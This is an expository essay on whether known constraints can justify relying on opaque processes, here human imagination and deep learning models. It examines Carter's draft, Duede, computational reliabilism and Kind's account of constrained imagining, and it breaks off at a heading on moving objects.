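# Overcoming a black box without eliminating it: can constraints justify trust in a process that stays opaque?

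## What does it mean to overcome a black box without eliminating it?

In the philosophy of science and of mind, a black box is a process whose inputs and outputs people can see without understanding how the process turns one into the other. Human imagination and deep learning models both have features of this kind. Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers, whose numerical parameters a training procedure sets from data. People rely on both imagination and these models, and philosophers disagree about whether people are entitled to do so.

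In *Imagine This*, Logan Carter (2024) proposes that known conditions, or constraints, let people "overcome (but not eliminate)" the black-box features of a process, so that they can explain why it is reliable, and be justified in relying on it, while its workings stay hidden. Carter's example is someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a doorway and imagines moving it instead of lifting it. They picture the couch and the doorway with particular dimensions, keep gravity at work in the scene, and see what happens. They can't say how their mind moved the couch or noticed that it would hit the frame, but they know what they held fixed, and if they measured properly, those things are true of the real couch. Carter then extends the idea from imagination to deep learning models.

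The text is an unpublished draft, last updated on 16 June 2024. Carter's entry on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, describes it as in progress. In November 2025 the entry listed no other version and no work that cited it, and nobody seems to have published a reply. The question it raises is already discussed in the literature, however. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to sort particle collisions. The sorting procedure keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second and discards the rest, and some physicists called the prospect of an opaque procedure "a nightmare". Philosophers also still disagree about what constraints add. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic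 networks with minimal theoretical constraints do not meet the requirements for scientific representation.

### Opacity and transparency

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, he counts a process as opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every "epistemically relevant" element of it. One unknown element is enough, so opacity arises easily and is hard to eliminate. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow.

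Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that the definition makes opacity relative to a person, so a network may become less opaque to the same person over time. The definition also concerns only relevant elements. Humphreys did not spell out what makes an element relevant. Zednik suggests that an element is something like a step between input and output, and that it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the output as a whole. Which elements are relevant therefore depends on who is asking. Take a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. The teller needs to know what sort of value goes into the income and address fields, and that the risk score is the number to pass on, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know about the steps between input and output. Even the engineer may learn little from a list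 of all the parameters, since many networks form high-level representations that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects to the word "relevant" in Humphreys's definition. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist can know the outcome of each, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is hard to believe that every addition is relevant, so again the simulation is not opaque. Letting relevance depend on the person's interests doesn't help much, because the simulation would then not be opaque to somebody who cares nothing about its workings. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Humphreys's definition remains the common starting point, and Carter adopts it, but the problem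 with relevance matters for Carter's distinction, because a person who already knew everything relevant would have no opacity to overcome.

The opposite of opacity is transparency, which Creel divides into three kinds.

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Large climate models tend to lose it. Their programmers join many smaller models together with local fixes that work but have no theoretical motivation, and in the end the tidy algorithm on paper may not be the one that runs.
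- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. They had known what the packages were for, but not everything about how the code did it.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon. Nobody could find that error by reading the algorithm or the code.

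A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone with the input data and the current weights could trace a small neural network neuron by neuron and still not see why it classifies a picture correctly. Machine learning also involves two algorithms, which Creel mentions only in passing but which matters a good deal for Carter. Engineers chose the algorithm that guides the training and know how it works, but they usually don't know the one that the network ends up with. Creel counts knowledge of either as functional transparency. Creel argues more broadly that when full transparency isn't possible, partial transparency is worth having if it is the kind that suits the task.

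### Discovery, justification and reliability

How much opacity matters depends on what people do with the output. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, where they test or defend them. The terms are often associated with Hans Reichenbach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains, but the thought is older. In 1840 William Whewell wrote that a discovery begins with a "happy thought" that no rule can reliably produce. On this view, an idea's merit depends on the later test, so a mysterious origin doesn't count against it.

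The couch example can involve either discovery or justification. If the person takes measurements and works out the answer on paper, they have used their imagination only to find something to check. If they hire a van without doing the calculation, they are treating the imagining itself as grounds for belief. Carter's draft replies to Eamon Duede, who holds that the opacity of deep learning models is harmless in discovery but a problem in justification. Carter finds the same split in the traditional view of imagination.

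Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, which some take to be the believer's mental life and others take to be whatever the believer can access by reflection. On their view, two people who are alike in these respects are justified in believing the same things. Externalists hold that facts about how the believer is connected to the world may matter too, even if the believer has no access to them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*).

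Process reliabilism is the externalist theory closest to the present subject. Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) treats as a turning point. For Goldman, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. He leaves the required proportion vague, but it must be well above one half and need not be 1. If the process uses earlier beliefs, as inference does, those beliefs must also be justified. In the couch example, carefully imagining from a careless guess at the couch's length would not yield a justified belief.

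The best-known objection is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but BonJour judges that he is not justified in believing it. Chicken-sexers, a more down-to-earth case, reliably sort male chicks from female ones with no idea how they do it. Some philosophers have concluded from this case that a person can know something without being justified in believing it.

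The couch example poses no special difficulty for a simple reliabilist, who holds that the belief is justified if that sort of imagining is usually right, even if nobody can say why. Carter also wants the person relying on the process to be able to explain why it is usually right. This is closer to what an internalist would ask for, although Carter does not take a side in the dispute.

### Carter's definition and the argument from analogy

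Carter defines "overcome" more narrowly than the word suggests. The black-box features of imagination are obstacles to *explaining how imagination gets its reliability*. Constraints overcome these obstacles because people can appeal to them in giving that explanation, even though the features remain. The explanation therefore has to show why the process is usually right, not how it reached a particular output. Someone might have a decent explanation of why imagining with measured dimensions tends to give correct answers, but none of how they reached their answer about a particular couch.

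Carter offers the definition as a reconstruction of what defenders of constrained imagination, such as Amy Kind, have in mind, but acknowledges that they do not state it in those terms.

1. People do not know all the relevant elements of their own imagination.
2. They can constrain it with things they do know, such as the size of a couch and the pull of gravity.
3. They can cite these constraints to explain why imagination, used in this way, is reliable.
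4. They can therefore rely on its outputs in the context of justification without knowing the rest.
5. People do not know all the relevant elements of a deep learning model either.
6. Engineers can constrain some of these models with prior knowledge. Carter's main example is the physics-informed neural network, which engineers train to satisfy a known physical equation as well as to fit data. A constraint may be soft, in which case training penalises violations, or hard, in which case the model satisfies it by construction.
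7. These constraints resemble the ones on imagination, since in both cases people draw them from prior empirical and theoretical knowledge.
8. By analogy, then, people can rely on the outputs of a suitably constrained model in the context of justification without knowing the high-level rules that it follows.

The argument depends almost entirely on the resemblance between the two sets of constraints. Carter shows that they have a similar source. The conclusion also requires that a constraint on a network helps explain the network's reliability, just as a known length helps explain why the imagined couch behaves like the real one.

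Carter concedes that the analogy "might appear too quick" and tries to strengthen it by arguing that constraints improve all three of Creel's kinds of transparency. Developers know at least the constraints that guide a model's training, which Carter counts towards functional transparency. They may set some of the weights themselves, which helps with structural transparency. If they restrict a weather model to data from one city, they know what data went into it, which helps with run transparency. If Carter is right, people know more about the model, but this does not yet explain why it is reliable.

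### Four responses to opacity

Carter's proposal is hard to judge partly because it is close to three other possible responses to an opaque process, and the draft moves between them.

One way to overcome a black box is to *eliminate* its opacity by learning everything relevant about how the process produces its outputs. Humphreys notes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. That would be because scientists had a better way to get the answer and no longer needed the simulation. Similarly, the calculation on paper for the couch gives the person something else to rely on but leaves the imagining as mysterious as before.

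People can also *reduce* opacity by learning more about a process without learning everything. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and that when a process is essentially opaque to someone, their own capacities limit how far they can reduce its opacity. In an example from Creel, Google researchers generated images of the features an image-recognition network used for the label "dumbbell", and the images contained forearms and biceps as well as weights. The researchers learned something about the network that its correct answers had not revealed, though they were still far from knowing how its neurons produced the label. They also had a reason to trust it less to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. People can therefore reduce opacity without overcoming it, since what they learn about the workings may reveal a fault instead of explaining the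 process's success.

To *overcome* opacity in Carter's sense is to explain why a process is reliable while its workings remain unknown. This differs from a *black-box reliability argument*, in which someone argues that a process is reliable without explaining why. Suppose a furniture mover has judged two hundred doorways by imagination and been right about a hundred and ninety of them. That record is a good reason to trust the next judgement, and it involves no theory of imagination. Humphreys took a similar line on simulations in an earlier book, which Creel criticises. He proposed improving the models by trial and error and treating the link between a model and its solutions as a black box. Carter calls arguments of this type "non-starters" because they leave people inside the black box they hoped to escape.

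That dismissal is too quick if the aim is justified reliance, since a long record of success is ordinary evidence and a reliabilist would accept it. An explanation is more useful when circumstances change. A mover who has dealt only with straight couches has little to go on when an L-shaped one arrives, whereas one who knows that the answers depended on accurate dimensions at least knows what to measure. But an explanation can also be wrong. A person may mean to picture a couch at its full two metres but picture it shorter. The constraint they would cite was then never in force, and a count of past mistakes is more likely to reveal this than reflection on the constraint.

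## Why would opacity stop an output from being justified?

Carter tries to answer an argument from Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Scientists keep making discoveries with deep learning, yet someone who read only the philosophers might conclude that good science with such models is nearly impossible. Duede thinks this mismatch arises because philosophers focus on outputs that scientists present as findings, when scientists use many outputs only as hints about where to look next.

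### Duede's argument

Duede spreads his case about findings over several pages. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. If scientists treat an output as a claim about the world, the claim needs justification.
2. To justify a claim, people have to examine the reasons that support it.
3. If the only thing behind the claim is that a network produced it, those reasons are the high-level rules that take the network from input to output.
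4. Nobody can find out what the rules are, because they took shape during training and no engineer wrote them.
5. So nobody can examine the reasons, and the claim remains unjustified.

As with Creel's small network, reading the weights doesn't reveal the rules. Duede contrasts networks with simple linear regression, in which each coefficient belongs to a measured quantity, so a reader can see how the model uses that quantity. A network's weights generally can't be interpreted this way.

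The claim that scientists have no adequate reasons left without the rules is the more doubtful step, because they still have test results. Duede grants that good results on data the network has not seen give strong inductive support for its accuracy, but he says such support typically falls short of most disciplines' standards. He asserts this in the paper without arguing for it.

Duede also changes Humphreys's definition slightly, calling a process opaque when it is *impossible* for a scientist to know all the factors relevant to "licensing claims" on the basis of it. On that wording, opacity gets in the way of justification almost by definition, because a factor counts as relevant only if scientists need it to license the claim. The dispute is then about whether they need the high-level rules to do so.

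### Harmless opacity in discovery

Duede's first example of harmless use comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between certain geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic one called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, where chance would have given 25. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed at a formula. They constructed awkward knots that broke the formula, revised it, and ended with a theorem: there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

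|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³,

where σ is the signature, vol the volume and inj a measure called the injectivity radius. The proof does not mention the network. Someone who distrusts deep learning completely can still check it.

The other example concerns where an earthquake's aftershocks occur. Duede reports that the best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, while a network scored 0.85. This gap gave geophysicists reason to think a better theory was available. They compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede concludes that a theory revised in this way is judged by the usual standards of geophysics.

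The separation is less complete here than with the knots. The researchers chose the three quantities because they matched the network's predictions, so if the network had relied on some quirk in the earthquake records, the revised theory could depend on it too. Geophysicists can rule this out by testing the theory on earthquakes that weren't used in training, and the opacity is harmless to the extent that this test is independent.

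### Track records, instruments and experts

Scientists do sometimes rely on outputs as claims in their own right. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, assumes that these claims can be justified and asks whether the justification is of a kind that philosophers already know. He considers three candidates.

The obvious justification is past success, which he calls brute induction. The record of deep learning as a whole is no help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good model. The record of a particular model is more promising, but engineers can often train many models that do equally well on the same test and then behave differently in use. Rare events also happen more often in the world than a test set might suggest. If scientists could see how a model worked, they could discard the ones likely to fail. Since they can't, they don't know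 under what conditions a model's good record will continue.

This is a good objection to stretching a track record too far, but it doesn't make track records worthless. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what a test can establish. Suppose engineers draw *N* test cases at random from the same distribution as the future cases, and nobody has used them to choose the model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits the chance that the test is misleading:

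P(|success rate on the test − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. The calculation uses no information about the inside of the model, but it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, and they often don't. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated, and that some medical networks learned to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of the images. Duede's complaint about induction is therefore about the range of cases it covers.

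His second candidate is the trust people place in scientific instruments, which he divides into two groups. A Geiger counter or a thermometer works by a physical process that connects it to the thing it measures. People can rely on such an instrument without knowing why it works if they have established by careful use when it gives consistent results. Alchemists relied on litmus in this way, and seventeenth-century astronomers relied on their lenses. A computer simulation, by contrast, carries out a procedure that somebody designed from known principles. To trust a simulation, scientists need to know those principles and when they apply.

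Duede argues that a deep network belongs in neither group, because no physical process connects it directly to the earthquake or the protein, and nobody knows which principles its learned procedure implements. Training is arguably a connection of a sort, since real earthquakes helped set the weights, but their influence stopped when training did, whereas the mercury in a thermometer responds to today's temperature.

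Duede thinks the essential opacity that Humphreys finds in most simulations is tolerable, because scientists can justify the equations and the method of solving them, and could in principle do the calculation by hand. So he accepts that people may rely on a process they can't follow if they know the principles that make it work, which is very close to overcoming opacity in Carter's sense. Duede objects to deep networks because they lack such principles, and Carter's reply has to be that constraints can take the place of those principles.

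The last candidate is trust in experts. If a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, the physicist may believe it because the mathematician has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede says this is acceptable only because someone competent can examine the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Some techniques estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, but people still have to guess at the reason. Nobody evaluates a mathematical proof by estimating how its author would have answered a slightly different question.

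This account fits mathematicians better than chicken-sexers, who can't state their reasons either. A hatchery can come to trust chicken-sexers by counting their mistakes. Duede could reply that this is induction again, not trust in expertise, but then much ordinary trust in skilled people is induction too. Grote and colleagues note a wider debate over whether human reasoning is any less opaque than a network's, and whether such a difference would matter.

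### Does Carter report Duede fairly?

Carter's account of Duede is mostly accurate. Carter sets out the three rejected candidates correctly and says that Duede does not deny that scientists can be justified in relying on opaque models. But Carter leaves out two qualifications. Duede says that access to a network's high-level logic will be required "in most cases", and he adds in a footnote that his argument assumes there is no other good reason to think the outputs reliable. Such a reason could not appeal to the network's logic and would have to rest on more than its accuracy in tests. Duede says that nobody has yet established an epistemology of that kind.

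Carter is trying to supply one. He therefore exaggerates the disagreement when he concludes "contra Duede" that opacity is unproblematic in a suitably constrained model, since Duede had left room for the proposal. Duede's footnote also sets a standard for the proposal. If the main reason to trust constrained networks turned out to be that they do well in tests, Carter would have offered Duede nothing new.

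Carter also makes Duede's position look more settled than it is. In the paper on discovery, Duede writes that "as of now" only transparency can justify outputs that scientists treat as findings. In the paper on instruments and experts, he assumes that scientists can be justified in trusting opaque models, and he puts some hope in experiments on the models themselves. It's hard to see how scientists could be justified in trusting opaque models now if only transparency can justify that trust.

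### What does justification require?

Someone might want at least three things before relying on an opaque process: for it to *be* reliable, *evidence* that it is reliable, or an *explanation* of why it is. Duede's argument is hard to assess partly because he asks for access to the rules without saying which of these the access is for. Someone who knew the rules could use them as evidence that the network was reliable, and also to explain why it was.

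BonJour's Norman, the clairvoyant who has no evidence about his own power, is supposed to show that being reliable is not enough. Keith Lehrer tells a similar story in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon gives Mr Truetemp a brain implant that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp doesn't know about the device. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. One day he correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that he *knows* it.

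Reliabilists have several replies. Alvin Goldman argues that Norman has evidence against his being clairvoyant. If he were, he would expect to have noticed by now that he had strange convictions that turned out to be true. He has noticed none, so he ought to conclude that he has no such power, and this undermines his belief. Goldman can therefore say that reliability justifies a belief only when nothing undermines it. In later work he suggested that we judge Norman harshly because clairvoyance resembles methods we have learned to regard as bad. Jack Lyons holds that a belief without supporting reasons is justified only if it comes from a cognitive system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, which a surgeon's implant did not. A reliabilist can also accept that Norman is justified and say that our intuitions about clairvoyants are weak evidence.

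Norman and Truetemp lack both evidence that they are reliable and an explanation of why they are, so even if BonJour and Lehrer are right that their beliefs are unjustified, the missing explanation may not be the reason. Suppose Truetemp checks a thermometer every morning for a year and finds that he was right each time, but still has no idea why. It would be strange to tell him that he isn't justified in believing that it is 104 degrees. Scientists who use an opaque network usually have test results too, so the two stories count less against them than it may seem.

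Hartry Field comes closer to asking for an explanation. In *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989) he discusses the view that numbers exist outside space and time and have no effects on anything. If so, it is puzzling that nearly every mathematical sentence that mathematicians accept is true, and Field thinks that a regularity like this calls for an explanation. If explaining it seems impossible even in principle, that is a reason to give up the mathematical beliefs. Epistemologists call such a reason a defeater, meaning information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have.

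Field asks for less than Carter does. He requires only that people have no good reason to think there couldn't be an explanation, not that they already have one. Deep networks seem to meet this demand, even though Grote and colleagues report that no widely accepted mathematical theory explains when and why they perform well on new data. Engineers train the networks on data about the world and adjust them to make fewer mistakes, so it is no mystery in principle that their outputs should tend to agree with the world. The same is true of a person who has measured the couch before imagining it. Norman might fail to meet the demand if nobody could conceive of a way for clairvoyance to work. The demand gives no special support to constraints, since an unconstrained network can meet it too.

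### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the most developed attempt to justify relying on opaque computation without making it transparent. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) designed it for computer simulations by applying Goldman's process reliabilism to simulation results. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas one from an unreliable machine is just luck.

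Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman in requiring reasons for trusting the checks on a simulation, because they want to make sense of the effort scientists put into those checks. A researcher who relies on a verification procedure should be able to say why it is reliable, but need not examine every step of the simulation. The worry is that those reasons will need reasons too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

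They list four sources of reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation.

- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program solves the mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real system. A researcher can then trust a result because the mathematics is sound and earlier results have matched the world.
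- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists build several different models and see which results they share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people while the other treated them as populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The population model had 5 to 10 per cent more people infected, which the researchers put down to its assumption that people mix evenly. If models with different faults agree, the result probably doesn't come from the faults of any one of them.
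- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Engineers keep the techniques that have worked and abandon those that haven't, so a method that has lasted brings some support with it.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, though it carries more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

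Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts what he now calls reliability indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, error handling and data quality. The second is the use of scientific knowledge in building the algorithm. The third is social, the debates and repeated experiments through which a community accepts or rejects the outputs.

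Durán illustrates why performance isn't enough with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on the same kind of scale as the aftershock models. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang built nothing about either into the network. Their tests were evidence that it could reproduce the labels on a set of photographs, but not that it could detect criminality.

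Durán thinks BenevolentAI, a system that links diseases, genes and drugs using published research, is a better case. Researchers used it to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers largely accepted the concern. In Durán's view, this exchange helped make the system reliable because it established where people could trust its suggestions. An algorithm may also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, matched local doctors' judgements in South Korea and Denmark much less well than people would have expected from its reputation in the United States.

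It isn't entirely clear whether computational reliabilism requires reliability or evidence of it. Under Durán's formal definition, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output, whether or not the person knows of any indicators. But *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, makes identifying the indicators the key to justifying the belief, and this reading fits the earlier paper better. On that reading, scientists can use the theory to decide which evidence to collect.

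Critics doubt that the evidence is always available. Grote and colleagues point out that expert approval and a history of use help only where experts already have settled standards for using a method, and machine learning tends to unsettle those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how far to rely on risk scores. Computational reliabilism may then assume the understanding of these models that it is supposed to provide. When a doctor and a model recommend different treatments, the theory suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the theory can't yet settle such conflicts.

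A more direct objection concerns new outputs. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) discusses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. When AlphaFold predicts a shape that nobody has determined by experiment, experts have no measurement to compare the prediction with and no general theory of folding to check it against. The paper concludes that the usual indicators fail in the cases where the system is most useful.

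This seems too strong. A reliabilist has to check only the process, not each output. Scientists can test AlphaFold on proteins with known shapes that were not used in its training, and then rely on it for similar proteins. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* itself accepts that computational reliabilism gives a basis for trusting the system in general. The objection is more convincing for proteins unlike any in the tests. For these, scientists need a reason to think that past success will carry over, and as in Duede's complaint about induction, the success rate alone isn't one.

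### What Carter needs

Carter could use computational reliabilism to reach the desired conclusion more directly. Building scientific knowledge into an algorithm is already one of Durán's indicators of reliability, so a physical equation in a network's training can count as evidence that the network is reliable. Carter would not have to show that the equation explains anything or rely on the comparison with imagination.

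If Carter accepts that evidence of reliability is enough for justification, the draft has no good reason to dismiss black-box reliability arguments. Ori Kinberg and Arnon Levy use that label in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* for certain defences of imagination. To dismiss such arguments, Carter has to show either that justified reliance requires an explanation or that an explanation provides something that evidence doesn't.

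The first option looks unpromising, because little is wrong with Truetemp's position once he has checked his thermometer for a year. The second is more promising, as the example of the mover and the L-shaped couch suggests. An explanation of why a network is reliable could tell scientists the conditions under which its track record will hold, which Duede finds missing from the track record itself. But Carter needs to show in which cases respecting a true equation makes an output likely to be true, including cases that nobody has tested, and not just that engineers trained the network to respect the equation.

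## How are constraints supposed to make imagination reliable?

Philosophers have mostly held that imagination can suggest ideas about the actual world but can't give anyone a reason to believe them. Myers, in *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*, traces this view to Plato and finds it in writers as different as Wittgenstein and Sartre, who wrote that "the image teaches nothing". The dispute is about imagining in pictures or other mental images. Few people worry about merely supposing something and working out what would follow, since that is ordinary reasoning.

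The traditional view usually rests on the idea that we choose what to imagine. A person can't decide to see the couch fit through the doorway, but can easily decide to picture it fitting. Egeland (2019), in *Imagination Cannot Justify Empirical Belief*, repeats Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison between learning about the world by imagining it and getting richer by handing yourself a dollar.

Choice alone can't be the whole problem, because people also choose what to reason about and how, yet, as Myers points out, reasoning can still justify beliefs. In the couch example, the person chooses the couch, the doorway and the question. But if they hold the dimensions fixed and let the couch move as a real couch would, they don't choose the answer.

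### Kind's two constraints

In *Imagining Under Constraints*, Amy Kind (2016) developed this idea into an account of when imagining can justify a belief. Egeland paraphrases its two conditions roughly as follows.

- *The reality constraint:* the person imagines the world as it really is in all relevant respects.
- *The change constraint:* if the person imagines a change to the world, all and only the relevant consequences of that change follow in the imagining.

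Kind's change constraint refers to "the logical consequences of that change". Taken strictly, this is too weak for the furniture examples, since it is logically possible for a couch to pass through a wall. The examples work only if the consequences include physical ones.

*Making imagination even more embodied* (Rucińska and Gallagher, 2021) quotes at length one of these examples, about a prospective parent called Imogen. She wants to know whether the nursery door will still open comfortably if she puts the crib against the west wall. Suppose the door is 80 centimetres wide and swings back against that wall, and the crib would leave 70 centimetres of the wall free beside the hinge. To meet the reality constraint, Imogen has to picture the room, the door and the crib at their actual sizes and positions. To meet the change constraint, she adds the crib, leaves the walls where they are, keeps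 the crib solid, and lets the door turn on its hinge until something stops it. The door then hits the crib before it is fully open.

She could get either one wrong. If she pictures 90 centimetres of free wall, she has the room wrong, and so the door opens fully in her mind. If she pictures the room correctly but imagines the door passing through the corner of the crib, she has the change wrong.

While Imogen is standing in a shop, only her beliefs about the room can constrain what she imagines, since the room itself can't. In a later paper, Kind compares such beliefs to the variables a programmer sets before running a computer simulation. Rucińska and Gallagher object that the beliefs may be false, and that even true ones may fail to constrain what she imagines. For example, someone who badly wants the crib to fit may imagine the room as larger than they remember it. Kind accepts that people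 sometimes set the wrong constraints or fail to abide by the right ones. Myers suggests treating Kind's two conditions as a description of success, and the imaginer's beliefs and other mental states as the means of achieving it.

Imaginers may not control, or even be aware of, some of those means. *Introduction* (Kind and Kung, 2016), which opens a collection on the subject, distinguishes constraints people impose at will from those the structure of their minds imposes on them. *Core Imagination* (Boardman and Schoonen, 2025) looks for constraints in core cognition, the basic expectations about objects and other things that people share without having studied them. The difference matters for Carter, who wants people to cite their constraints when explaining why they are reliable. Imogen can cite a measurement, but she may not know what rule made the imagined door stop.

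### Tesla, Grandin and the comparison with simulation

Kind's second paper, *How Imagination Gives Rise to Knowledge* (2018), discusses two people exceptionally good at constrained imagining, the animal scientist Temple Grandin and the electrical engineer Nikola Tesla, to show that it can work. Grandin designed a new dip vat, a pesticide bath that rids cattle of parasites, by imagining it from a cow's point of view. She was confident that the cows would go through calmly before she had seen one do so. Tesla wrote in his autobiography that he built and ran his inventions in his mind, changing them until he could find no fault, and only then made them. "Invariably my device works as I conceived that it should," he wrote, claiming twenty years without an exception. Kind argues that these imaginings not only supplied the designs but also justified Grandin's and Tesla's beliefs that they would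 work, and that the rest of us can do the same, though less well.

Tesla's record is more mixed than that. In *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, Kinberg and Levy note that he admits later in the same autobiography that when he was younger his ideas were "almost as a rule delusive". In later years he ran many futile experiments on sending messages and power without wires, and announced inventions that never appeared. A report on the papers he left at his death found that his work over his last fifteen years was mostly speculative and somewhat promotional, and included no sound new methods for getting the promised results.

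Tesla blamed his early failures on ignorance. He wrote that his mental pictures had been clear enough, but his "knowledge of principles was very limited". This fits Kind's account fairly well, because a vivid picture that unfolds by the wrong rules should mislead. The account explains his later failures less well, since they came after decades of practice. Tesla also said that his devices worked because their effects could be calculated in advance, so Kinberg and Levy suspect that the calculation provided the justification. They develop this suspicion into a dilemma for the constraints approach as a whole.

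Kind's other argument relies on an analogy with computer simulation rather than on memoirs. Suppose the owner of a cattle facility watches a simulation in which cows walk calmly through Grandin's vat. The owner now has a reason to believe that the design works. Grandin ran much the same simulation in her head, so she had a reason too. Kind adds that the owner might already believe everything that went into the program and still not know what it would show. Egeland replies that in that case the owner's earlier beliefs already supported the conclusion, and the simulation only helped the owner see that support and believe the conclusion because of it. He agrees that Grandin ends up with a justified belief, but disagrees with Kind about where the justification comes from.

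Another problem with the comparison is that the reasons for trusting a simulation may not apply to imagination. Kinberg and Levy see two possible grounds for trusting a simulation: it has done well in many test runs, or people have good reason for confidence in its code and the theory behind it. Nobody can inspect Grandin's imagination the way they can inspect code. She could list many facts about cattle that she had put into the scene, but not the steps by which the imagined cows came to walk forward instead of panicking. So the comparison helps her only if she has a record of success, or if the facts she can list largely determine what the cows will do.

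### Everyday success and evolution

Black-box reliability arguments do not address that mechanism. The simplest one appeals to everyday success. People imagine jumping a stream before they jump, or where a rock rolling down a mountainside will end up, and Timothy Williamson assumes they are often right.

Williamson also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. He thinks the basic function of imagination is to provide knowledge of practical matters. An imagination that filled the mind with wildly unlikely scenarios would be almost as bad as none, so natural selection should have favoured one that attends to scenarios that matter and develops them realistically. He dismisses the alternative explanations that imagination evolved as a by-product of some other ability or because it helped people to attract mates.

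Kinberg and Levy think Williamson has overlooked a more popular hypothesis, that imagination evolved mainly for dealing with other people. Someone whose ancestors needed to guess what a rival was thinking might be good at that and poor at imagining how a rock will roll. Even if Williamson is right about the function, selection requires only that a trait did better on balance than the alternatives available at the time. Where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, selection can produce a system whose alarms are mostly false. Vision also evolved and is reliable, but the experimental evidence for vision is strong, and it is hard to think what else eyes would be for.

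The argument also has to apply beyond streams, to cribs and electric motors. Williamson says that imagination is reliable for more than tasks like those it evolved to serve, because it tends to use something like the rules of deductive logic, which preserve truth on any subject. Stuart (2020), in *The Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, replies that this step needs a further argument. Imogen, for example, could not work out how far a door swings from logic alone.

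Williamson says a little about how imagination works. He thinks a person can choose the opening scene, and the imagination, "left to itself", then develops it realistically by default. This amounts to a built-in version of Kind's change constraint, and psychologists have tested a similar idea.

### What people get wrong about moving objects

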